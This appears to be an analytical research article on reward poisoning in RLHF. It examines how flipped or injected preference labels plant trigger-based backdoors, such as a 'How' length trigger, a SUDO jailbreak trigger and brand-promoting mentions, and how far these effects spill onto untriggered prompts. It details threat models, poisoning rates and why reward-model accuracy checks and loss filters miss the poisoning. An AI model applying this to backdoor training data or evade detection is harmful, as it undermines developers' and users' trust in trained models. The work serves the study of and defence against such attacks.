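# When reward poisoning aimed at a trigger changes a model's behaviour on every prompt

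## How a poisoned reward reaches a model, and how spillover is measured

Reward poisoning is an attack on the stage of training in which a language model learns from scores. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its scores. The grader is usually another model, trained on people's comparisons between answers. Someone who tampers with those comparisons, or with the grader, can change what the finished model does, and attackers generally want the change to stay hidden until a chosen word or phrase appears in the prompt. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this with the word "How". They altered the comparisons so that longer answers won more often on questions beginning with "How". The resulting model wrote longer answers to those questions and, to a lesser extent, to other questions too.

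A trigger is the word, phrase or feature of the prompt that the attacker intends to set off a behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that appears with the trigger and is absent otherwise. Spillover is a difference in behaviour, on prompts without the trigger, between the poisoned model and a model that went through the same training on clean data. No one seems to have designed a study to measure spillover, so much of the evidence comes from result tables that researchers made for other purposes, usually to show that an attack works.

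### The training pipeline

This kind of training is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers. Without this supervised fine-tuning, a model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

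Next come preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. A reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to reproduce these choices. The usual bridge between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

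Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, and $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. The reward model's score for an answer $y$ to the prompt is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If an attacker flips a label, $y_w$ and $y_l$ swap places in that expression, and training on that pair pushes the scores in the opposite direction.

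The last step trains the model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy: a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible answer a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for each prompt. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

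Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over prompts and then over the answers that the policy writes. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The KL penalty matters because reward models are reliable only on text similar to their training data, and a policy that moves too far can collapse into nonsense that scores highly.

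The objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses as its starting point: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In theory, then, the policy's behaviour on a prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt, so changing the reward only on prompts that contain a trigger would change the policy only on those prompts. Actual training does not fully achieve this separation, because a reward model may learn a broader rule than the attacker intended and a network uses the same weights for every prompt.

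Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this step. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that score above expectation and lowers the probability of those that score below it. A second network predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each answer's score with the scores of the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

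Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs. A poisoned pair therefore acts directly on the policy under DPO, whereas under PPO it affects the policy only through the reward model's scores.

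Best-of-N is a cruder method, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. When this is done at the moment of use, the model's weights don't change, so any change in the answers comes from the reward model's scoring. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the chosen answers. Lambert calls that rejection sampling and uses "best-of-N" only for selection at the moment of use, but in a looser sense the term covers both.

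A language model can also replace human annotators as the judge. It receives instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict or a score, which developers use to label preference pairs or directly as the training reward. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), much of the training after pretraining now relies on language-model judges and GRPO. Any bias the judge has, accidental or planted, then affects the labels or rewards it produces.

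### Where the attacker gets in

The most limited attack changes only labels. Wang and colleagues assumed an annotator who cannot write prompts or answers and can only say which of two answers is better. This attacker needs a trigger that already occurs in the data, so they chose "How". In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed an annotator who also contributes prompts, puts the word "SUDO" at the end of harmful requests, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Because this attacker adds pairs, the trigger can be a string that no ordinary user would type.

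Judges can also be poisoned. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a judge's training data with a one-token trigger, placed in the answers being evaluated, and tripled the score the judge gave the attacker's model. The attack doesn't require preferences either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through poisoned training data in a setting where rewards come from automatic checks of the answer rather than from a reward model.

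The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered or added. *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on preference data needed a rate of 1–5%. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, 0.5% came to 212 conversations, which one busy annotator could plausibly supply.

An outside annotator who poisons the preference data can influence the policy only indirectly. During PPO, the policy generates its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker cannot dictate or mislabel an answer. The attack depends on the reward model learning the intended rule from the poisoned pairs and the policy then learning it from the scores. Rando and Tramèr also had to assume that developers use the same prompts for reward-model training and PPO, because otherwise the policy might never encounter the trigger during training.

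When a prompt contains the trigger, the attacker wants the reward model to score the attacker's preferred answer higher and the policy to learn to write it. Without the trigger, both should behave as if the data had not been poisoned. Rando and Tramèr name this specificity as one of the attacker's two goals. It matters because testers who do not know the trigger will see only the model's ordinary behaviour.

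Training can then end in one of three ways. In a clean backdoor, the model's behaviour changes only when the trigger is present. In spillover, behaviour also changes on prompts without the trigger, either less than on triggered prompts or just as much. In the third case, the attack has no effect, either because there were too few poisoned pairs to change the reward model or because the reward model changed but the policy did not learn the behaviour it rewarded.

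### The spillover ratio

Whether an attack leaked matters less than how much, and for that it helps to have a single number. Divide the change without the trigger by the change with it:

$$\text{spillover ratio} = \frac{P_0 - C_0}{P_1 - C_1}$$

$P$ is some measurement of the poisoned policy, such as average answer length, and $C$ is the same measurement of a policy trained on clean data. The subscript 1 marks prompts with the trigger and 0 marks prompts without it. Suppose the clean policy writes 100 words on average with or without the trigger, while the poisoned policy writes 140 with it and 110 without. The attack added 40 words with the trigger and 10 without, so the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. The ratio is 0 for a clean backdoor, which changes the measurement only when the trigger is present, and 1 when the change is the same with or without the trigger.

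One extra word on ordinary prompts and four on triggered prompts also give a ratio of 0.25, though hardly anyone would notice either change, so the raw differences belong beside the ratio. If the attack failed, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. When a behaviour is measured as a percentage and already appears in nearly every triggered answer, a stronger attack can still raise the percentage for ordinary prompts but can barely raise it for triggered ones. Ratios for word counts and ratios for percentages are therefore only loosely comparable.

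Most of the difficulty lies in $C$. Clean training also changes a model, so comparing the poisoned policy with the model it started from can mix the effects of ordinary training with those of the attack, even though the starting model is always available and needs no extra training. Suppose the starting model in the invented case wrote 80 words, and ordinary training alone accounts for the rise to 100. Measured from the starting model, the poisoned policy has gained 60 words with the trigger and 30 without. The ratio doubles to 0.5 because both gains include 20 words that have nothing to do with the attack. This could easily happen with length, as Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF.

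Kim and Choi's experiment shows how large such background movement can be. Their models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a built-in preference for one animal scored the lists. They tested whether that preference would reach the model through the scores alone. Training also moves a model for unrelated reasons, such as learning the required format, so Kim and Choi paired each run with another that used the same initial weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. The movement common to both runs had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal they were looking for, so a before-and-after comparison would have measured mostly the shared movement. Measuring spillover requires a clean judge as the control instead of a second biased one, but it needs a paired run for the same reason.

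The ratio requires a baseline policy trained on clean data, with the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and settings as the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues trained such a baseline. Many experiments have something less exact, and their ratios deserve correspondingly less trust. Comparing the poisoned policy's triggered answers with its own untriggered ones is also not enough, because the gap shows that the trigger has some effect but not whether the untriggered answers have drifted too. Differences between the prompts can also be mistaken for differences in behaviour. When the trigger is an added string like "SUDO", an experimenter can avoid this by running every prompt with and without the string. But questions that begin with "How" are different questions from the rest, and even Wang and colleagues' clean policy gave them slightly longer answers, averaging 65 tokens (words or pieces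 of words) against 62.

### Why the reward model's accuracy is not enough

Training a policy takes much more compute than testing a reward model, so papers on poisoning often report the reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. But on prompts without the trigger, the policy's behaviour can change even when this accuracy holds up, and can stay the same when it drops.

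Rando and Tramèr show that a reward model can be badly corrupted without the backdoor appearing in the policy. With no poisoning, their smaller reward model ranked 73% of pairs correctly when the trigger was present. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut that to 42.5%, which is below chance. Yet the backdoor appeared in the policy only when about 5% of the data was poisoned. Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 5% lowered the reward model's accuracy only from 30.4% to 28.2%, and a reader could not have predicted the change in the policy's behaviour from those two figures.

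Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the margin can matter more. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, training is very slow even when the ranking is perfect, and a much less accurate model with widely spread scores can train the policy faster. The paper also points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on stored answers, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found in practice that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results under PPO, and that some of the top scorers failed to help when they had been built from a different base model than the policy.

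The same gap can hide spillover. Suppose poisoning adds half a point to the score of every long answer, with or without the trigger. In a test pair where the better answer is short and leads by two points, the short answer still wins, so accuracy does not change. But the policy receives the extra half point each time it writes a long answer, and over thousands of updates that may be enough to make its answers longer. The "How" experiment is consistent with this. On prompts without the trigger, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 43.55% of test pairs and the poisoned one in 44.32%, a difference of less than one percentage point, while the policy's answers to such prompts grew by about nine tokens.

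## Longer answers with and without the trigger word

The "How" experiment is the clearest published case of spillover because Wang and colleagues trained a clean baseline and reported each measurement separately for questions with and without the trigger. They designed their attack, RankPoison, to make answers longer because commercial providers charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. They also wanted the model to stay about as harmless as it would be after ordinary training, since a visibly less safe model would reveal the attack.

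They started from LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned it on 52,000 instruction-answer examples. The preference data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of about 330,000 answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used only the harmlessness labels, so the clean reward model learned to score the safer answer higher, and any link between its scores and length was incidental. They then trained the policy with PPO on prompts from the same set. The poisoned runs repeated all of this with 5% of the labels flipped, or roughly 16,500 pairs.

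In the backdoor version, the attacker flipped labels only on "How" questions where the longer answer had originally lost. Among such pairs, RankPoison selects for a large effect on length and a small one on safety. A control run flipped the same share of labels, drawn at random from the same pool, so it also rewarded longer answers to "How" questions. These questions make up less than a quarter of the data, and the attacker reversed more than a fifth of their labels, which is a large share. Choosing the pairs required access to the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues describe as a worst case.

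### What the trigger changed

| Measurement | Test prompts | Clean baseline | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | with "How" | 65.27 | 67.08 | 80.82 |
| | without | 62.26 | 61.29 | 71.09 |
| Answers longer than the baseline's | with "How" | – | 45.90% | 70.15% |
| | without | – | 37.62% | 54.37% |
| Pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | with "How" | 32.89% | 58.63% | 64.82% |
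| | without | 43.55% | 44.04% | 44.32% |
| Pairs where the reward model scores the safer answer higher | with "How" | 70.97% | 62.65% | 60.15% |
| | without | 69.72% | 70.05% | 70.09% |
| Harmful answers | with "How" | 1.87% | 9.70% | 2.61% |
| | without | 8.49% | 19.60% | 14.26% |

RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 15.55 tokens (24%) on questions with the trigger word "How" and by 8.83 tokens (14%) on questions without it. The spillover ratio is 8.83/15.55, or about 0.57, so the trigger itself accounts for fewer than seven of the extra tokens on "How" questions. The attacker had changed no labels on the questions without the trigger.

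The second decimal of that ratio is unreliable. Wang and colleagues give no error bars and mention no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the lengths would vary between training runs of the same model. The baseline lengths are also slightly inconsistent. The harmfulness figures imply that "How" questions were about 16% of the test prompts, which would put the baseline's overall average at 62.75 tokens, but the paper gives 63.10. If one of the two separate baseline lengths is slightly off, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.66. None of these values is close to zero, the ratio a clean backdoor would give.

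The appendix contains two pairs of sample answers from the backdoored model, all of them refusals. The model used 87 tokens to answer a question about making a bomb at home when the question began with "How" and 77 when it began with "What should I do". It used 110 tokens to answer a question about hotwiring a car that began with "How do you" and 56 when the question began with "Can you help me". The clean baseline used 46 tokens for the "How" question about the bomb and 88 for the one about the car. There are no baseline answers to the reworded questions, so the samples can't show spillover on their own. The extra length in the backdoored model's answers to the "How" questions is mostly further warnings and a suggestion to ask a professional.

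### The reward looked conditional

In the reward model, the attack's effect was almost entirely limited to prompts with the trigger word. On test pairs with "How", the share in which the longer answer scored higher rose from 32.89% to 64.82%. On the other pairs, the share barely changed. A spillover ratio computed from these shares would be about 0.02, compared with 0.57 for the policy's answer lengths.

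One could suspect that the share of pairs is simply a blunt instrument, and that a small rise in it corresponds to a moderate rise in length. The other runs count against any such simple conversion. Wang and colleagues also tried both kinds of flips with no trigger, on questions of every sort, and all six comparisons can stand side by side:

| Attack | Test prompts | Change in share of pairs where the longer answer scores higher | Change in the policy's average length |
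|---|---|---|---|
| RankPoison, "How" trigger | with "How" | +31.93 points | +15.55 tokens |
| RankPoison, "How" trigger | without | +0.77 | +8.83 |
| Random flips, "How" trigger | with "How" | +25.74 | +1.81 |
| Random flips, "How" trigger | without | +0.49 | −0.97 |
| RankPoison, no trigger | all | +8.65 | +22.53 |
| Random flips, no trigger | all | +4.54 | +10.41 |

The strangest result is in the third row, where random flips moved the reward model's ranking of "How" pairs by almost 26 points, but the policy's answers to "How" questions grew by less than two tokens. RankPoison without a trigger moved the ranking by a third as much but added more than twelve times as many tokens.

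The most likely explanation is that length and harm are correlated in this dataset. The clean reward model, which was trained only on harm, scored the longer answer higher in only a third of "How" pairs. The longer answer to these questions was therefore usually the more harmful one, presumably because someone who asks how to do a dangerous thing gets either a short refusal or a long set of instructions. A reward model that has learned to favour compliance will then also appear to favour length on the test pairs. Random flips seem to have taught the reward model to favour compliance, since harmful answers to "How" questions rose from 1.87% to 9.70% while their length hardly changed. RankPoison avoids the pairs with the clearest safety difference, so its flips teach the reward model more about length and less about harm.

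The test pairs also don't closely resemble what the policy writes by the end of training, which is mostly refusals of sixty or seventy tokens. In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues varied the number of passes over the data in reward model training, and the policy's answers were shortest in the setting where the reward model appeared to prefer length most strongly.

This leaves two possible explanations for the nine extra tokens on ordinary questions. The poisoned reward model may have given longer answers a small bonus on every prompt, or it may have given the bonus only after "How" and the policy generalised to other questions. A simple, direct test would be to score shorter and longer versions of the policy's own answers to ordinary questions with both the clean and the poisoned reward model, and see whether the poisoned one rewards the added length more. Wang and colleagues scored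 the finished answers with only the clean reward model, and found that its average score on ordinary questions fell from 2.32 for the baseline to 2.02 for the poisoned policy. So the clean reward model would not have favoured the new answers overall, but that is consistent with both explanations.

The question is also unresolved in theory. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives exactly how one flipped label shifts the training gradient of a reward model, but not how the resulting error affects the policy. That effect may depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

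### Harmful answers on ordinary questions

The attacker wanted to make answers longer without changing how harmful they were. Wang and colleagues measured harmfulness with BeaverDam-7B, a separate classifier that rates answers in 14 categories of harm, and counted an answer as harmful if any category scored above 0.5. With RankPoison, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.49% to 14.26% on questions without the trigger, but only from 1.87% to 2.61% on questions with it.

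The formula for the spillover ratio returns 7.8 here, which nobody should take seriously. All the percentages for "How" questions fit a test set of 268 prompts, so the rise from 1.87% to 2.61% is a rise from five harmful answers to seven. Two answers could easily be chance. The increase on ordinary questions is a different matter. There were probably around 1,400 of those, which makes it about 80 additional harmful answers, and a difference of that size is nearly five times the standard error one would expect from the choice of prompts. (Variation between training runs could still be larger than that, and a single run can't rule it out.)

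Oddly, flipping labels on "How" questions did most of its damage on other questions. Part of the reason may be that "How" questions in this dataset are easy to recognise as dangerous. The clean policy failed on fewer than 2% of them, so if poisoning made the policy slightly less strict, failures would rise first on the questions where it was already less reliable.

In the control run, which flipped labels at random, answers to ordinary questions were about a token shorter than the baseline's, but the share that were harmful more than doubled, from 8.49% to 19.60%. So the increase requires neither longer answers nor a classifier biased towards flagging them. The simplest reading is that any flipped harmlessness label also teaches the model to tolerate harm, whatever else the attacker meant it to teach, and that RankPoison's choice of pairs weakens this effect without removing it. Random flips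 raised the harmful share by 11.11 percentage points on ordinary questions, which the attacker had not targeted, and by 7.83 points on "How" questions, a ratio of 1.4. This ratio is meaningful because the model gave 26 harmful answers to "How" questions where the baseline gave five.

Again, the reward models' ranking accuracy did not reveal the problem. On pairs without the trigger, both poisoned reward models ranked the safer answer higher about 70.1% of the time, slightly more often than the clean reward model's 69.7%. Wang and colleagues list among their limitations that, more generally, a reward model that was better at ranking safe answers did not reliably produce a safer policy.

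### A working backdoor, or a leaky one

Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a success. Their main evidence is a prompt-by-prompt comparison in which the poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the baseline for 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other prompts. They treat 50% as the threshold an attack has to pass, so the second figure looks barely above chance. Later papers have repeated this reading. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises the result as a backdoor that produces unusually long responses whenever a prompt starts with the trigger word, and mentions no lengthening on other prompts.

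But 50% is probably the wrong point of comparison, because the measure counts only answers that are strictly longer than the baseline's. This is why the baseline scores 0.00% against itself. Both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so two models with the same ancestry can easily produce the same refusal word for word. Every such tie counts as not longer. With many ties, a policy whose tendency to ramble had not changed would score well below 50%. The random-flip control suggests this, since only 37.62% of its answers to ordinary questions were longer than the baseline's although the average length had barely changed.

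The spillover ratio from the prompt-by-prompt figures depends heavily on the value used for "no effect". It is 0.22 at 50%, but at 40% it is 0.48, much closer to the 0.57 from average lengths. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so the averages are the better guide.

The trigger word "How" made a real difference to answer length, and an attacker who only wanted to run up costs might welcome longer answers to other questions too. But the backdoor did not meet the goal Wang and colleagues state, which is longer answers only when the trigger is present. The model's answers to everything else were also 14% longer and noticeably more harmful. A tester who didn't know the trigger could measure both changes by comparing the model with a clean one.

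### The same attack without a trigger

Most of the paper concerns the version with no trigger, where the attacker wants longer answers to every prompt. RankPoison raised the average length from 63.10 tokens to 85.63, and 73.10% of answers were longer than the baseline's. Random flips raised the average to 73.51 tokens. Harmful answers rose from 7.41% to 9.90% with RankPoison and to 13.65% with random flips.

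When RankPoison could flip labels on any kind of question, it added 22.5 tokens to the average answer. When it was restricted to "How" questions, it still added 8.8 tokens to the average answer to other questions, about two fifths as much. The comparison isn't exact, because the backdoor version chose its pairs under a tighter safety filter, but it shows that the restriction confined the effect to "How" questions rather less than one might have expected.

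Wang and colleagues checked the trigger-free attack under several other conditions:

- With LLaMA-13B, the largest model they could afford to train, the average rose from 68.28 to 84.53 tokens.
- With OPT-6.7B, an older model, it rose only from 54.58 to 60.89. Even clean training had left 41% of this model's answers harmful, so it was a poor subject to begin with.
- On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, another public preference dataset, it rose from 42.34 to 55.12, while random flips had practically no effect on length.
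- With random sampling in place of greedy decoding, it rose from 72.88 to 97.30.

The last of these matters most for the backdoor result, because it shows that the lengthening is not an artefact of greedy decoding. None of the four checks included a trigger, so the spillover has been shown with only one model, one dataset and one way of generating text. The lengthening also depends on the poisoning rate, since neither RankPoison nor random flips made most answers longer at 1%, and RankPoison did so only at 3% or more.

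In another variant, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. The resulting policy used them in 76.31% of its answers, compared with 1.70% for the baseline. This experiment had no trigger either, so it can't show a leak, but it does show how strongly a policy can respond to a small change in the reward. Under the exact solution of the training objective, adding a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward for every answer with an exclamation mark multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Going from 1.70% to 76.31% multiplies the odds by about 186, and $\ln 186 \approx 5.2$, so a bonus of $5.2\beta$ would be enough. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is about half a point of reward, which changes a predicted preference from 50% to only 62%.

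PPO doesn't reach the exact optimum, and the bonus surely varied across prompts, so this is only an estimate of scale. Still, it makes the first explanation of the "How" result quite believable, because a length bonus of that size would reverse few rankings.

The only defence in the paper is a filter on training loss. Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, expecting flipped labels to be among them, and then retrained. Against the trigger-free attack, this cut the average answer from 85.63 tokens to 76.83, removing about two fifths of the added length, but harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%. RankPoison favours pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally, and a wrong label on such a pair doesn't produce a large loss. The filter probably removed many correct labels on difficult pairs instead. The paper reports no result for the filter against the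 "How" backdoor.

### Later experiments with length

The trigger-free attack also lengthened answers from newer models trained with a different method, DPO. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of labels using the RankPoison procedure and trained three models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, answers became 44% longer for Phi-3.5-mini, 29% for Llama-2-7B and 25% for Llama-2-13B, with standard errors of one or two percentage points. On HH-RLHF the increases were 55%, 108% and 163%, but the standard errors for the two Llama models were 36 and 55 points. These figures average the relative change on each prompt, so a few prompts with very short baseline answers can raise them, and they aren't directly comparable with the 36% rise in average length that Wang and colleagues found.

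Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest number of flips that achieves a given effect, but their analysis also has a consequence for spillover. Suppose the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only the weights. Then two sets of flips produce the same reward model whenever they add up to the same total shift in features, no matter which prompts they came from. The effect of flipping labels on "How" questions can be limited to those questions only if the features distinguish them from other prompts. In their DPO runs, where the features could also change, they replaced RankPoison's flips with a set 8% to 30% smaller, chosen using this analysis, and answers were still much longer than after clean training.

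Their main results include no version with a trigger, and no one appears to have repeated the "How" experiment. Its spillover ratio has apparently been measured only once, three years ago, and the models now in general use are much larger and more capable than LLaMA-7B.

The most similar recent study plants its backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, without using a reward. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 12 billion parameters to write either short or long summaries of documents. In 2% of the short-summary examples, they put a phrase such as "Tell me seriously" before the instruction and replaced the short summary with the long one. On a set of legal cases, the trigger made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, averaged over ten training runs for each model, and on news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. Without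 the trigger, the poisoned models wrote summaries of almost the same length as models trained on clean data, which shows that an increase in length can be confined to prompts containing the trigger.

Two differences from the "How" experiment could explain the contrast. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the other 98% of the terse examples gave the model a short summary to copy whenever the trigger was absent, but PPO has no such examples. If length barely affects the reward model's scores on ordinary questions, only the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers at their old length. Second, "Tell me seriously" is an unusual thing to write before a request for a summary, whereas "How can I" and "What should I do to" are two ways of asking the same question.

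Li and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of trigger matters even without a reward. In a second experiment, they used "Briefly" as the trigger in a dataset where the normal instruction was "Tersely". The poisoned models wrote long summaries after "succinctly", "compactly" and other near-synonyms that never appeared in the poisoned examples. Clean models also wrote more after these words than after "Tersely", but the poisoned models wrote far more, often approaching the length they wrote when told to be verbose.

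## Favourable mentions of a brand or group in nearly every answer

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data to make a model mention a chosen company or group, either favourably or unfavourably. The mentions turned up in nearly every answer, but the attack used no trigger word, so they are neither a failed backdoor nor spillover from one. They show how far a rewarded preference for an entity spreads when nothing in the data ties it to a particular kind of prompt. Praise for Coca Cola in an answer about wrinkles is also easier to spot than a shift towards longer answers, which can be hard to see in an average.

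### Six targets and two datasets

Baumgärtner and colleagues targeted Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tried each target with positive and with negative sentiment on two datasets, which makes 24 combinations. The datasets were HH-RLHF, with 43,835 training pairs from conversations with an assistant, and SHP, with 348,718 pairs of replies to Reddit posts.

The attacker in the "How" experiment could only flip labels, but this one also supplies answers. A language model rewrote good answers from the dataset to include a remark about the target. The answer about wrinkles, for instance, gained a comparison with Coca Cola, which "has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years". In about half of the added pairs, a rewritten answer was marked as better than the one annotators had originally rejected. The rest were contrast pairs, in which an answer that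 mentioned the target in the wrong tone was marked as worse. The added pairs made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1.0% of SHP. The share of prompts affected was higher in SHP (5.1%, compared with 2.3% in HH-RLHF) because SHP has about nine pairs for each post.

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and the reward model was a three-billion-parameter version of the same model. The policy was first fine-tuned with supervised learning on data that included the rewritten answers, so it had seen examples of the behaviour before any reward was used. It then went through three rounds of best-of-N, with 32 answers sampled per prompt and fine-tuning on the top-ranked ones.

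### How far the mentions spread

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers mentioning the target in the intended tone rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 combinations succeeded. The table shows the share in per cent after supervised fine-tuning and after the third round.

| Target | HH-RLHF, positive | HH-RLHF, negative | SHP, positive | SHP, negative |
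|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 9.2 → 100.0 | 1.9 → 55.7 | 24.4 → 99.7 | 13.3 → 38.9 |
| Coca Cola | 7.9 → 99.9 | 0.8 → 11.2 | 3.2 → 6.1 | 3.8 → 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 11.6 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 29.8 → 99.5 | 9.7 → 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 12.1 → 99.5 | 2.4 → 75.2 | 18.9 → 96.3 | 2.7 → 1.2 |
| Refugees | 3.1 → 99.7 | 0.3 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 33.9 | 3.0 → 16.4 |
| Shell | 13.9 → 99.9 | 1.5 → 52.2 | 31.1 → 93.4 | 5.3 → 3.0 |

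On HH-RLHF, all six targets ended with favourable mentions in more than 99% of answers. On SHP, Baumgärtner and colleagues count four of the six as reaching at least 95%, but this includes Shell, which had favourable mentions in 93.4% of answers and reached 95.2% only when mentions in any tone were counted.

These percentages describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked first for each test prompt, so the ranking may account for part of the late figures, and the rate among all the policy's answers could be lower. A language model judged the tone and agreed with manual labels about 90% of the time, so differences of a few points between targets don't mean much.

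The target brand or group appeared in almost every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. In one example, a Reddit user asked what size of breathing tube would fit a polar bear. The policy's answer after supervised fine-tuning did not mention Pfizer. After one round of best-of-N it recommended a Pfizer tube, and by the third it praised the company's vaccines, saying it had seen them "work quite well with bears". Another policy, asked to suggest a question for a staff meeting, proposed that everyone name their favourite thing about Antifa. Baumgärtner and colleagues call the attack over-aggressive for this reason. They suggest that an attacker might prefer mentions on certain prompts only, and leave that to future work.

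So there is no triggered condition to compare with, and we can't compute a spillover ratio. The experiment doesn't show whether a trigger would have confined the mentions to triggered prompts or they would have spread to other prompts, as the extra length did.

The size of the change is easier to judge on prompts unrelated to the brand, since a clean policy would hardly ever mention Pfizer when asked about polar bears. Judging it on a question about soft drinks would require a properly trained clean baseline. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) traced brand recommendations through three open training pipelines and found that the recommended brand shifted at the DPO stage in all three, although the DPO data contained almost no comparisons between brands. Ordinary preference training can evidently change which brands a model recommends without any attacker.

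### Why ordinary pairs did not hold the preference back

On HH-RLHF, more than 95% of the preference pairs were clean. One might expect so much clean data to teach the reward model that a good answer doesn't normally advertise anything. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why it may not. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to any answer that mentions the target in the intended tone, and let $m(y)$ be 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other. The predicted probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ becomes

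$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + b\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)]\big)$$

In an ordinary pair, neither answer mentions Pfizer, so both values of $m$ are 0 and the size of the bonus $b$ has no effect on how well the pair fits. Only the poisoned pairs determine $b$, and in those pairs an answer that mentions Pfizer in the intended tone never loses. Their prompts ranged from caffeine to the American Civil War, so they shared no feature that the reward model could have tied the bonus to.

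The usual accuracy check also failed to reveal the bonus because of the same cancellation. On clean test pairs, the 24 poisoned reward models ranked the better answer higher 71.0% to 73.0% of the time, much like the clean models.

In supervised fine-tuning, the policy had clean answers to copy, like the short summaries in Li and colleagues' experiment. This presumably helped keep the mentions fairly rare at the start, between 0.3% and 31.1% of answers. Best-of-N training then replaced those clean examples with the answers the reward model ranked first.

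### What the reward model learned to reward

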